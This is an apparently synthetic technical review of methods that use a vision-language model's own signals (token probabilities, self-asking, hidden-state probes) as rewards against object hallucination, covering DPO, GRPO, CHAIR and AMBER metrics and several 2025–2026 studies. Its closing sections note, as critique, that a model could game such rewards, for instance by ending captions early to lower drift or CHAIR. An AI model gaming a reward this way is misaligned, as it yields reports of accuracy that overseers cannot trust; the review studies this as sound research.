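# Internal model signals as reward for reducing hallucination in multimodal language models

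## Multimodal hallucination, reward signals and how both are measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, for example to caption photographs, read documents or answer questions about a scene. These models hallucinate, meaning that they write fluent statements the image does not support, most often by naming an object that is absent. Most training against hallucination relies on external feedback, which consists of scores, labels or corrections from people or a separate model. This feedback is based on the finished text, not on the model's internal computation. A newer line of work trains models using internal signals, which are quantities from the model's own computation, such as the probabilities it assigns to words with and without the image.

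### From image and prompt to the next word

Most of the experiments in this field run on the LLaVA family of open models. In LLaVA, an image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and a small trained layer projects each vector into the space of word embeddings, as Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. The language model therefore receives the image as a run of extra tokens beside the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one). From there it works like any other language model. At each step it computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, for the latest position. A final matrix converts that vector into one number per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts those numbers into probabilities. The decoder picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. For an image $v$, a prompt $x$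 and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the log-probability of the whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid v, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Each term in this sum depends on the image, the prompt and the words already written, but the image's influence can be small. The language model has learned from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which, and this expectation, independent of any image, is the language prior. The training data is heavily weighted toward text. Sun and colleagues compare LLaVA's 150,000 synthetic image dialogues with the more than 100 million examples in Flan, a text-only instruction collection.

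*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that captioned a picture "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when the picture had no fork. The researchers had trained two helper models, one to predict objects from the image alone and one to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text model predicted fork, spoon and bowl, so the mistake came from what usually goes with a plate of food. Among the captioning systems they tested, those that hallucinated more also tended to make more errors of this type. Almost all the systems hallucinated more on test images with object pairs that never appeared together in the training captions.

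### Two kinds of modality conflict

Modality conflict is disagreement between what the image shows and what the text favours, and "the text" can mean two different things.

The prompt can conflict with the image. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this case as a mismatch between the information in the visual and textual inputs. Its example is a photograph of a dog surfing, paired with the question "What color is the ball?" There is no ball, but a model may answer that it is green. The mismatch can also concern an attribute, as when the prompt mentions a red apple and the image shows a green one, or a relationship, as when the prompt describes a cat on the table and the image shows it on the floor. The paper introduces MMMC, a dataset of such questions for training and testing.

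The language prior can also supply the competing text when the prompt is neutral. "Describe this image" asserts nothing false, yet the model still mentions the fork. *IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which scores a model's answers by the model's own log-probabilities, traces hallucination to this imbalance, and most work on internal rewards targets it too. The source of the competing text affects what an internal signal can detect. If "fork" stays probable after the image is removed, the language prior is the likely cause, but if "green" stays probable without the image of the surfing dog, the cause is less clear because the question still presupposes a ball.

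### Rewards, policies and preference pairs

A reward is a number that scores an answer, and training raises the probability of answers with high rewards. The policy is the model being trained. The trainer measures how far the policy has changed by comparing it with the reference model, a frozen copy usually made at the start of training.

A badly chosen reward can increase hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioning systems with and without reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a score for similarity to human-written captions. In one system, TopDown, reinforcement learning raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 but also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Hallucination also rose in two of the other systems, stayed level in one and fell slightly in one. Rohrbach and colleagues guessed that CIDEr penalises an invented object too lightly.

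Many methods replace absolute scores with comparisons. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same input, one marked as better. The pair is on-policy if the current model produced the answers, and off-policy if they came from elsewhere, such as human annotators or a stronger model. On-policy pairs contain the current model's own mistakes, which is one reason to use them in internal-signal methods. They can also be built without annotators or a second model, since the model that writes the answers can score them too.

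### DPO and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning on language models, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

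Here $x$ stands for the entire input, image included, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

The optimal policy is the reference model, reweighted towards answers with a high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

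$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences is the DPO loss:

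$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, giving more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

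The log-ratio inside the loss is the implicit reward. (Rafailov and colleagues include the factor $\beta$, which is constant and does not change any ranking.) If the policy gives an answer twice the probability that the reference model gives it, the implicit reward is $\log 2$, about 0.69. This reward can therefore be computed for any answer from a model and a known earlier version of it, and methods such as IRIS use it to score answers.

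The implicit reward measures what training has made more probable relative to the reference model, so it tracks visual accuracy only if the earlier training favored visually accurate answers. The $Z$ term also cancels only between two answers to the same input. Scoring the same answer with and without the image involves two different inputs, each with its own unknown constant. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the input, since both lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. A method that subtracts the text-only implicit reward from the image-conditioned one may work very well, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

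### Group-based reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, needs scores in place of pairs. For each input the policy writes a group of answers, and a reward function scores every one. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

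$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ and lowers that of the rest, within limits on the size of each update and usually with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The group mean replaces the separate value network that older methods train to predict expected reward. Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal. This rarely happens with a continuous internal signal because exact ties are rare. However, rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 also produce advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, so when the signal is noisy, a meaningless difference in the second decimal can cause as large an update as a real difference.

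### Four kinds of internal signal

Researchers have tried four kinds of internal signals as rewards. The most direct is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Trainers often also measure how much this value changes when the image is missing or damaged, which is called visual dependence.

Self-judgement means asking the same model a further question about its answer. In a procedure known as self-asking, *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) asks "Is there a *X* in this image?" for each object the model has mentioned and reads the probability of "yes". The PSRD method, from *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), asks about each phrase and reads the probabilities of "grounded" and "hallucinated". These are also token probabilities, but they come from the model's verdict on the answer rather than from the answer itself.

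Attention weights determine how strongly each position draws on each image token as the model computes the next hidden state. Researchers can read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained on them, or compare them directly. Wang and Lai, for example, compare the hidden state at an object word with the one produced when a uniform grey image replaces the picture. If the two are nearly identical, the image probably had little influence on the word.

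An internal signal of any kind can be used in one of two ways. It can determine what earns a reward, by ranking the sampled answers or supplying the $r_i$ in GRPO, or it can determine which tokens receive the reward. Standard DPO weights every token of an answer equally, and GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so a penalty for the invented fork applies equally to "plate" and "broccoli". Multiplying each token's term by a weight, such as its visual dependence, concentrates the update on the tokens that depend most on the image. A method that uses the signal this second way may still rely on an answer key or another model to judge whether the answer is right. The term "self-reward" tends to blur the distinction between using an internal signal and doing without external feedback.

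### How researchers count hallucinations

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues. A script splits the caption into words, reduces them to the singular and maps synonyms onto the 80 object categories of COCO, a large annotated image collection, so that "player" counts as "person". It then checks each object against COCO's annotations and against the captions that people wrote for the same image. The human captions matter because COCO's labels have a category for "dining table" but none for a coffee table, which people also call a table. Two numbers come out:

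$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a model captions two pictures. The first shows a person, a dog, a bench and a bicycle, and the model writes "A woman sits on a bench with a dog and a backpack." This caption mentions four objects, one of which, the backpack, is hallucinated. The second picture shows a laptop, a cup, a chair and a book, and the caption "A laptop beside a cup" mentions two objects, both real. One of the six mentioned objects is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/6, or 16.7%. One of the two captions contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIRs is 1/2, or 50%.

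Object HalBench, as Li and colleagues use it, applies these two scores to 300 image descriptions. AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), widens the vocabulary to 337 objects and uses the prompt "Describe this image." It reports the following for each response, averaged over all responses:

- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated
- coverage, the share of annotated objects that the response mentions
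- hallucination rate, the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object

AMBER calculates CHAIR for each response and then averages the scores. The two captions above score 25% and 0%, so their average is 12.5%, compared with 16.7% when pooled. Their coverage is 3/4 and 2/4, or 62.5% on average. AMBER also has a fourth score, Cog, for objects that annotators marked in advance as likely hallucinations, and a separate set of yes/no questions.

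Word matching also introduces errors. Wang and Lai found that the CHAIR script counts the colour "orange" as a fruit, "tied" as a tie and the dog in "no dog" as a dog. On their COCO sample, such errors account for only 9 of the 431 hallucinations counted for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but 127 of the 440 counted for Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model that writes captions more than three times as long. These results suggest that noise makes up a larger share of the remaining score for better models.

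MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions of eight types across twelve topics. They cover counting, attributes, spatial relations and things that are not in the image. In the last type, the prompt conflicts with the image, which CHAIR never tests. GPT-4 grades each answer without seeing the image, using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. On two models' responses, its judgement of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched human judgement in 94% of cases. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

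### Why coverage belongs beside CHAIR

CHAIR has the same weakness. A model that wrote only "A dog" for the first picture would score a perfect 0% while mentioning one object in four. When Wang and colleagues cut responses off at different lengths, coverage and hallucination rate both rose with length, and hallucinated objects appeared mostly in the middle and later parts. A training method could therefore lower CHAIR by teaching the model to stop early. Among the models they tested, MiniGPT-4 had a coverage of 63.0% and a CHAIR of 13.6%, compared with 49.4% and 5.5% for Qwen-VL. The trade-off is not inevitable, since GPT-4V did better than both models on both measures (67.1% and 4.6%).

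Methods in this field can also reduce coverage when they reduce hallucination. On AMBER, CLOSE at its strictest setting lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR from 7.7% to 0.5%, but coverage falls from 51.7% to 35.5%. Removing one component of PSRD improves CHAIR from 3.9% to 3.5% but lowers coverage by 6.5 points. Because of this tradeoff, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall, another name for coverage, alongside CHAIR. How much coverage to give up depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted complete captions or correct ones.

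### The same model, different scores

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, is still the usual starting point for these experiments. Its scores before further training should be the same in every paper.

| Source of the score | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage | AMBER hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, AMBER | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | – | – |
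| Li and colleagues, IRIS | 8.8 | 50.1 | 40.4 | 2.18 | 54.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PSRD | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 1.55 | 46.3 |
| Wang and Lai, CLOSE | 7.7 | 51.7 | 36.0 | – | – |

The PSRD row matches the original AMBER figures exactly, which suggests that PSRD copied them and did not run the model again. The gap between the two baselines is proportionally largest on MMHal-Bench. GPT-4V scores 3.49 there in both the IRIS and PSRD tables, so that gap is roughly a third to a half of the gap between either baseline and GPT-4V.

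Test settings probably explain much of the spread. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) measures CHAIR with a request to describe the image "in detail" and a limit of 512 tokens, which encourages longer captions than AMBER's prompt does. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses 500 randomly chosen COCO images and reports results for both greedy search and beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once. Decoding alone can change the score. Rohrbach and colleagues measured a CHAIRs of 12.2% for one captioning system with a beam of five and 10.8% with a beam of one. The version of GPT-4 that grades MMHal-Bench answers may also contribute to the spread. Even within the CLOSE paper, the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates in 50.0% of its COCO captions and 36.0% of its AMBER captions.

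These differences are big enough to reverse a conclusion. Li and colleagues list HA-DPO, a preference-training method that uses GPT-4 feedback, with an AMBER CHAIR of 7.8%. That is one point better than their own baseline but no better than the original AMBER figure. On Object HalBench, they list LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained on human preferences, with a CHAIRs of 58.0%, worse than the untrained model. The PSRD paper lists it at 38.1%, clearly better than the untrained model, though the two tables may refer to different sizes of LLaVA-RLHF. The safest comparison is between a method and the baseline that the same researchers ran under the same settings. A gap of about a point between results from different papers carries almost no information.

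## What a model's internal states reveal about its own hallucinations

An internal reward can reduce hallucination only if the model's internal states contain information about its errors that its text does not reflect. If those states contained the same errors as the caption, a reward built on them would reinforce the errors. Researchers have tested this premise mainly with probes and self-asking, and most results support it.

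A successful probe shows that a classifier can detect an error from the model's hidden states, but the model may not use that information when generating text. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the part of the computation that holds the signal and check whether the text changes too. If they use the signal as a reward, training can increase the reward without improving accuracy, so a signal that detects hallucinations in a fixed model may stop detecting them in a model trained on it.

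### Objects behind a black patch

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, took 500 images from the COCO training set, which many vision-language models have seen in training, and covered one object in each with a black patch. They then asked "Is there a … in the image?" about that object for both the original and masked images. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly for 95.4% of the originals but only 49.0% of the masked images. Larger models were not reliably better. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL correctly answered "no" for 94.2% of the masked objects, compared with 64.2% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

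To find where the error arises, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether an image contains a given type of object. They trained the probes on normal images labeled for the object's presence and tested them on masked images. Probes on the image positions were 100% accurate at the start and still 94.92% accurate deep in the language model. Probes on the text positions improved after a single layer and stayed more accurate than that in the deeper layers. The model's own answers, read from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", were right only 80.79% of the time.

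Only the output layer, the final matrix that scores the vocabulary, comes after the last of these layers, so the researchers attribute most of the bias to it. They also found that when the model captioned a picture of a remote, a bed and a person, the output layer scored "TV" and "laptop", which often appear alongside a remote, higher than other absent objects.

The 14-point gap may not come entirely from the output layer, however. That layer uses only the hidden state at the last position, while each probe averages the states over many positions and is trained on one narrow question. The average could contain the information even if it does not reach the last position in a usable form.

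Obliviate, the repair that Li and colleagues propose, is better evidence. It retrains only the output layer, about 2% of the parameters. The training lowers the probability of phrases in which the model had named absent objects, and it continues ordinary training on correct text to keep the model fluent. Hallucination fell in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Since the earlier layers stay frozen, the hidden states for a given image and text are the same before and after, so the improvement must come from a change in how the output layer turns those states into words. Some of the improvement may come simply from making words such as "laptop" less likely everywhere, which would also reduce mentions of absent laptops.

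### Asking the model about its own caption

A second gap lies between answering a question about an object and mentioning it in a caption. Wang and Lai measured it by self-asking, showing the model the image without the caption. Their score compares the two possible answers:

$$p = \frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}} + P_{\text{no}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{yes}}$ and $P_{\text{no}}$ are the total probabilities that the model gives to the various spellings of "yes" and "no".

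If $p$ below 0.5 counts as a rejection, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 62% of its own hallucinations on COCO and 58% on AMBER. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 62% and 44%. The four models in the study rejected only 1–9% of real objects. The study's main measure is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random hallucination as riskier than a random correct mention. Guessing would give 0.5. Self-asking reached 0.90 and 0.94 for LLaVA and 0.94 and 0.95 for Qwen3-VL-8B. It needed no training and used labels only to check the results.

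The text already in a caption may lead a model to mention objects it would reject if asked about them. Wang and Lai tested this by asking the question again with the unfinished caption included. The share of hallucinations that the model affirmed rose by 5.8 to 9.5 points, while the share for real objects moved by at most 2 points. Of the hallucinations the model had rejected, only 14–24% flipped to "yes". The preceding text therefore explains some of the gap but not most of it, although the test also changed the format of the conversation. Another possible explanation is that captioning and answering questions are different tasks. When captioning, the model has to choose a next word, and "handbag" can be the most likely one even when the model considers a handbag unlikely to be in the image.

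Self-asking has weaknesses that matter for a reward:

- **It shares the model's bias.** Li and colleagues put essentially the same question to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and it affirmed 51% of the masked objects. When the rest of the scene strongly suggests an object, the separate question can fail too.
- **Its scale differs between models.** To flag the riskiest 35% of mentions, the threshold for $p$ is 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL-8B. In single-precision arithmetic, 55% of Qwen3-VL-8B's stored AMBER mentions tie at exactly 1.
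- **It gets harder to use late in a caption.** The share of hallucinated mentions rises from about 3–8% in the first third of a caption to 21–41% in the last third. A fixed threshold that flags 35% of all mentions wrongly flags 5–18% of the real objects in the first fifth and 30–50% in the last.
- **It depends on the answering mode.** Qwen3.5-9B has a thinking mode, meant for reasoning before an answer. Self-asking had an AUROC of about 0.80 with this mode switched on and 0.93–0.95 with it off.

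### Four signals in the hidden states

Self-asking misses 38–56% of hallucinations because the model affirms them. To catch some of these, Wang and Lai compute four signals from the hidden states around each object word. Let $h_t^{(l)}$ be the hidden state in layer $l$ at the first token of the object word, $I$ the image and $I^\circ$ a uniform grey image of the same size.

Image dependence is the grey-image comparison from the previous section, expressed as a number:

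$$S_1 = 1 - \cos\!\big(h_t^{(l_1)}(I),\; h_t^{(l_1)}(I^\circ)\big)$$

Low values point to hallucination, whereas for the other three signals high values do.

Novelty compares the state with those of the ten most similar object mentions from other images, $\mathcal{N}_{10}$:

$$S_2 = -\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_{10}} \cos\!\big(h_t^{(l_2)},\, h_j\big)$$

Visual drift measures how far the model has moved away from the image since it began writing:

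$$d = v\big(h_{t_0}^{(l_d)}\big) - v\big(h_{t-1}^{(l_d)}\big), \qquad v(z) = \frac{\lVert B^{\top} z\rVert^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

The matrix $B$ holds the six main directions along which the hidden states of this image's tokens vary, so $v(z)$ is the fraction of a state's squared length that lies in those directions. The position $t_0$ comes just before the caption, and $t-1$ comes just before the object word. If $v$ were 0.30 at $t_0$ and 0.10 just before "handbag", the drift would be 0.20.

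Hesitation is the entropy $H$ of an early guess at the next word:

$$e = \frac{H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h_{t-1}^{(l_e)}))\big)}{\log |V|}$$

Here $W_U$ is the output layer and $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation before it. Both are applied to a layer near the end but before the last. Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size $|V|$ keeps the value between 0, when one word has all the probability, and 1, when all words are equally likely.

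These signals do not carry over well from one model to another. On COCO, drift has an AUROC of 0.72 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.51 on Qwen3-VL-8B, which is close to guessing. Novelty shows the opposite pattern, with 0.53 on LLaVA and 0.71 on Qwen3-VL-8B.

Training a probe on a signal helps, but the unevenness remains. Wang and Lai rank the mentions by the signals, treat the riskiest 12.5% as hallucinated and the safest 50% as real, and fit a linear probe to the hidden states of both groups. They then repeat this for ten rounds, re-ranking the mentions partly by the probe's scores. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained this way, each on a single signal.

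| Model and dataset | Image dependence | Novelty | Drift | Hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 0.875 | 0.392 | 0.859 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.554 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, COCO | 0.885 | 0.794 | 0.523 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, COCO | 0.809 | 0.731 | 0.776 | 0.572 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 0.800 | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.728 | 0.795 |
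| Qwen3.5-9B, AMBER | 0.833 | 0.776 | 0.656 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AMBER | 0.635 | 0.790 | 0.818 | 0.553 |

Image dependence is the most consistent signal across models and datasets. It is the best single signal for all four models on COCO, but its score drops to 0.635 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AMBER. For LLaVA on COCO, the probe trained on novelty does worse than guessing, so it tends to rank real objects as riskier than hallucinated ones. A probe trained on all four signals beats every single-signal probe in all eight rows.

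The four-signal probe needs only 100 to 200 unlabelled images and reaches 90–94% of the AUROC of a linear probe trained on official annotations. The method still depends on some labels, because Wang and Lai used annotated images to choose which layers to read. The probe worked best on layers around the middle of each model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an annotation-trained probe scored 0.929 at layer 20 of 36 and 0.906 at the last layer, which fits the finding that most of the information survives until the output.

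### Hallucinations the model affirms

The hidden states help somewhat in detecting objects that a model both invents and affirms. The four-signal probe ranked 68–82% of these hallucinations among the riskiest 35% of all mentions, compared with 17–29% of the real objects that the model affirmed. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, among mentions with similar values of $p$, adding the hidden states to self-asking raised the AUROC from 0.50–0.77 to 0.65–0.86.

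Real objects are far more common than invented ones, though, which limits the practical benefit. Qwen3-VL-8B's captions for the COCO development images contained 3,053 object mentions, of which 651 were hallucinations. At a rejection rate of 62%, the model affirmed about 247 of the hallucinations, along with at least 2,180 real objects. Even at the best end of both ranges, the probe would flag about 200 of these hallucinations and 370 real objects, or nearly two real objects for each invented one.

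Wang and Lai therefore combine the two rankings, with a weight of 0.7 on self-asking and 0.3 on the probe. On the COCO development images, this raised AUROC from 0.896 to 0.919 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.941 to 0.952 for Qwen3-VL-8B. At the same number of refused mentions, the combined score missed 22 fewer hallucinations than self-asking alone across all four models on COCO (95% interval 6 to 39). On AMBER it missed 8 fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Self-asking thus provides most of the usable information, and the hidden states add a small correction. CLOSE uses the combined score to remove objects while the model writes the caption.

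### Predicting an error before the first word

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, tested whether a model's internal states can predict an error before the model has written anything. They asked eight models 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Two-thirds were yes/no questions, and the rest included requests for descriptions, counting questions and questions that the image could not answer. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the benchmark's and labeled it as hallucinated or not. On a sample of 200 answers, its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators 97% of the time. "Hallucination" is broader here than in captioning, because GPT-4 also flagged completely wrong answers, including answers to mathematical questions.

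The probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers. Each read one vector from a single pass over the image and question. The researchers took vectors from the vision encoder and, at five depths in the language model, from the last image token and the last question token. They trained the probes on 80% of the questions and validated them on the other 20%. The table gives AUROC for each model.

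| Model | Vision encoder | Last image token, final layer | Last question token, first layer | Last question token, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Molmo-V1-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
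| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last question token in the final layer predicts errors well in seven of the eight models. The exception is FastVLM-7B, whose best result from any position was only 0.71. Several models did slightly better at an earlier layer. Molmo, for example, peaked at 0.94 halfway through its layers.

These scores probably do not measure visual evidence alone. Three models already reach 0.86 in the first layer, where little information from the image can have reached the question's last token. The probe may be recognising difficult kinds of question, which would help it predict errors because error rates varied from about 7% for attribute recognition to 47% for questions about video and time. Averaged over the models, AUROC within the video and time category was 0.456, worse than guessing. However, that category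 has only 170 questions, so the validation set would contain about 34 of them.

HALP's score is also limited as a reward because Kogilathota and colleagues compute it before the answer begins. Every answer to the same question therefore gets the same score. In GRPO, all the advantages would be zero, and in DPO, the score would be the same for the preferred and rejected answers. The score is better suited to deciding whether the model should answer at all or whether to pass the question to a stronger system, and the researchers propose both uses.

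### Reading every attention head

A reward must distinguish good answers from bad ones, which requires a signal from the answer itself. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reads the output of every attention head in every layer at the end of an answer, sentence or annotated passage. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the output is $O_{l,h} = A_{l,h}V_{l,h}$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ holds the vectors that the head combines using those weights.

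This produces far more numbers than the task needs, and an ordinary probe can latch onto accidental patterns in the training data. VIB-Probe therefore compresses the head outputs $v$ into a vector $z$ of 256 numbers and trains on two terms at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}(y, \hat{p}) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z \mid v)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label. The second penalizes differences between $z$ and random noise, which encourages the probe to keep only information that helps the prediction. Removing the second term lowered the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of detection quality, from 82.35% to 71.91% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on M-HalDetect.

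M-HalDetect required the most human labelling of the tests. Experts had marked passages in 16,000 detailed image descriptions, 12,800 of which were used for training. The other tests compare answers or captions with existing reference labels. The researchers also tested simpler scores, including the model's average token probability and a standard hidden-state probe. The AUROC values below are averages over four models.

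| Test | Average token probability | Hidden-state probe | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (yes/no questions about objects) | 0.643 | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| AMBER (yes/no questions) | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| M-HalDetect (descriptions) | 0.599 | 0.784 | 0.867 |
| COCO captions | 0.569 | 0.718 | 0.750 |

The comparison with token probability bears most directly on the premise. The model's confidence in its own words is barely better than guessing on descriptions and captions, while probes on the same computation do much better. The difference shows that the internal states hold information that average confidence misses, at least for a probe that has had labels to learn from. (Average confidence is not the same as visual dependence, which would require a second pass without the image.)

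On COCO captions, VIB-Probe's 0.750 is well below the 0.90 or more that Wang and Lai obtained by self-asking. The tasks differ, since VIB-Probe evaluates whole sentences and self-asking evaluates single objects, but a more elaborate probe does not necessarily extract more information than a direct question.

### Answers that do not need the image

A model can also answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) studies "mirages", confident answers that the model would have given even if the image were missing. The paper tests whether hidden states can be used to detect, when the image is present, that the model is relying on something else.

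The researchers labelled responses automatically by running each question with and without the image. They labelled a response a mirage if the answer stayed the same and the wording of the two texts had a cosine similarity above 0.7. They labelled it a non-mirage if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or replied that it needed the image. They set aside unclear cases.

A probe could score well just by learning which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning, then looked for pairs with the same image in which one wording produced a mirage and the other did not. On these pairs, a linear probe on Ovis2.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, was right 72.2% of the time across three benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 61.2%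 of the time.

Probes that used the difference between the two states in a pair did much better, at 91.8% and 77.4%. This task is easier, however, because the probe always has the matching example for comparison. A system that scores one new answer has no matching example, so the other probes' lower figures are a better guide to how much information a reward could draw from the model's internal states.

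Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that mirages have two causes. In some cases, the model may ignore the picture and answer from its language prior. In others, it may form false visual content internally and answer as if it had seen it. The main support for this distinction is that the probes work best on radiology questions, whose wording offers few clues to the answer, and less well where the wording offers more. They present the distinction as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to future work.

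The label also depends on whether the model relied on the image, not on whether its answer is correct. If a model correctly answers that a banana is yellow but would have given the same answer without the photograph, the rule labels the answer a mirage. A reward that penalises mirages would penalise that correct answer along with the hallucinations.

### From reading a signal to rewarding it

VIB-Probe provides some evidence that the internal signals a probe reads can also affect the text. When the probe's risk score passes a threshold, Zhang and colleagues use its gradient to find the attention heads that contribute most to the score, turn those heads down and generate the token again. On 500 COCO images, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 59.3% to 44.9%. The heads therefore influence what the model writes, but it is less clear that the probe found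 the right ones, since PAI, which strengthens attention to the image without a probe, lowered the figure to 46.7%. The results table has no coverage score, so part of the improvement could come from captions that mention fewer objects.

None of these studies trains a model to improve its own signal, so they cannot show whether the signal would stay valid under such training. Some of their measurements give reason to doubt that it would. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, drift hardly separates hallucinated objects from real ones at the same position in a caption. It predicts hallucination mainly because both increase as the caption gets longer. A model rewarded for low drift could therefore earn the reward by ending its captions early.

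Novelty has a different problem, which is that it tends to be high for rare objects. On AMBER, objects mentioned at most five times make up 5–8% of all mentions but 29–50% of those ranked most suspicious by novelty, and more than half of these rare objects are in the image. Rewarding low novelty would encourage the model to mention common objects and leave out unusual ones, even when they are clearly visible.

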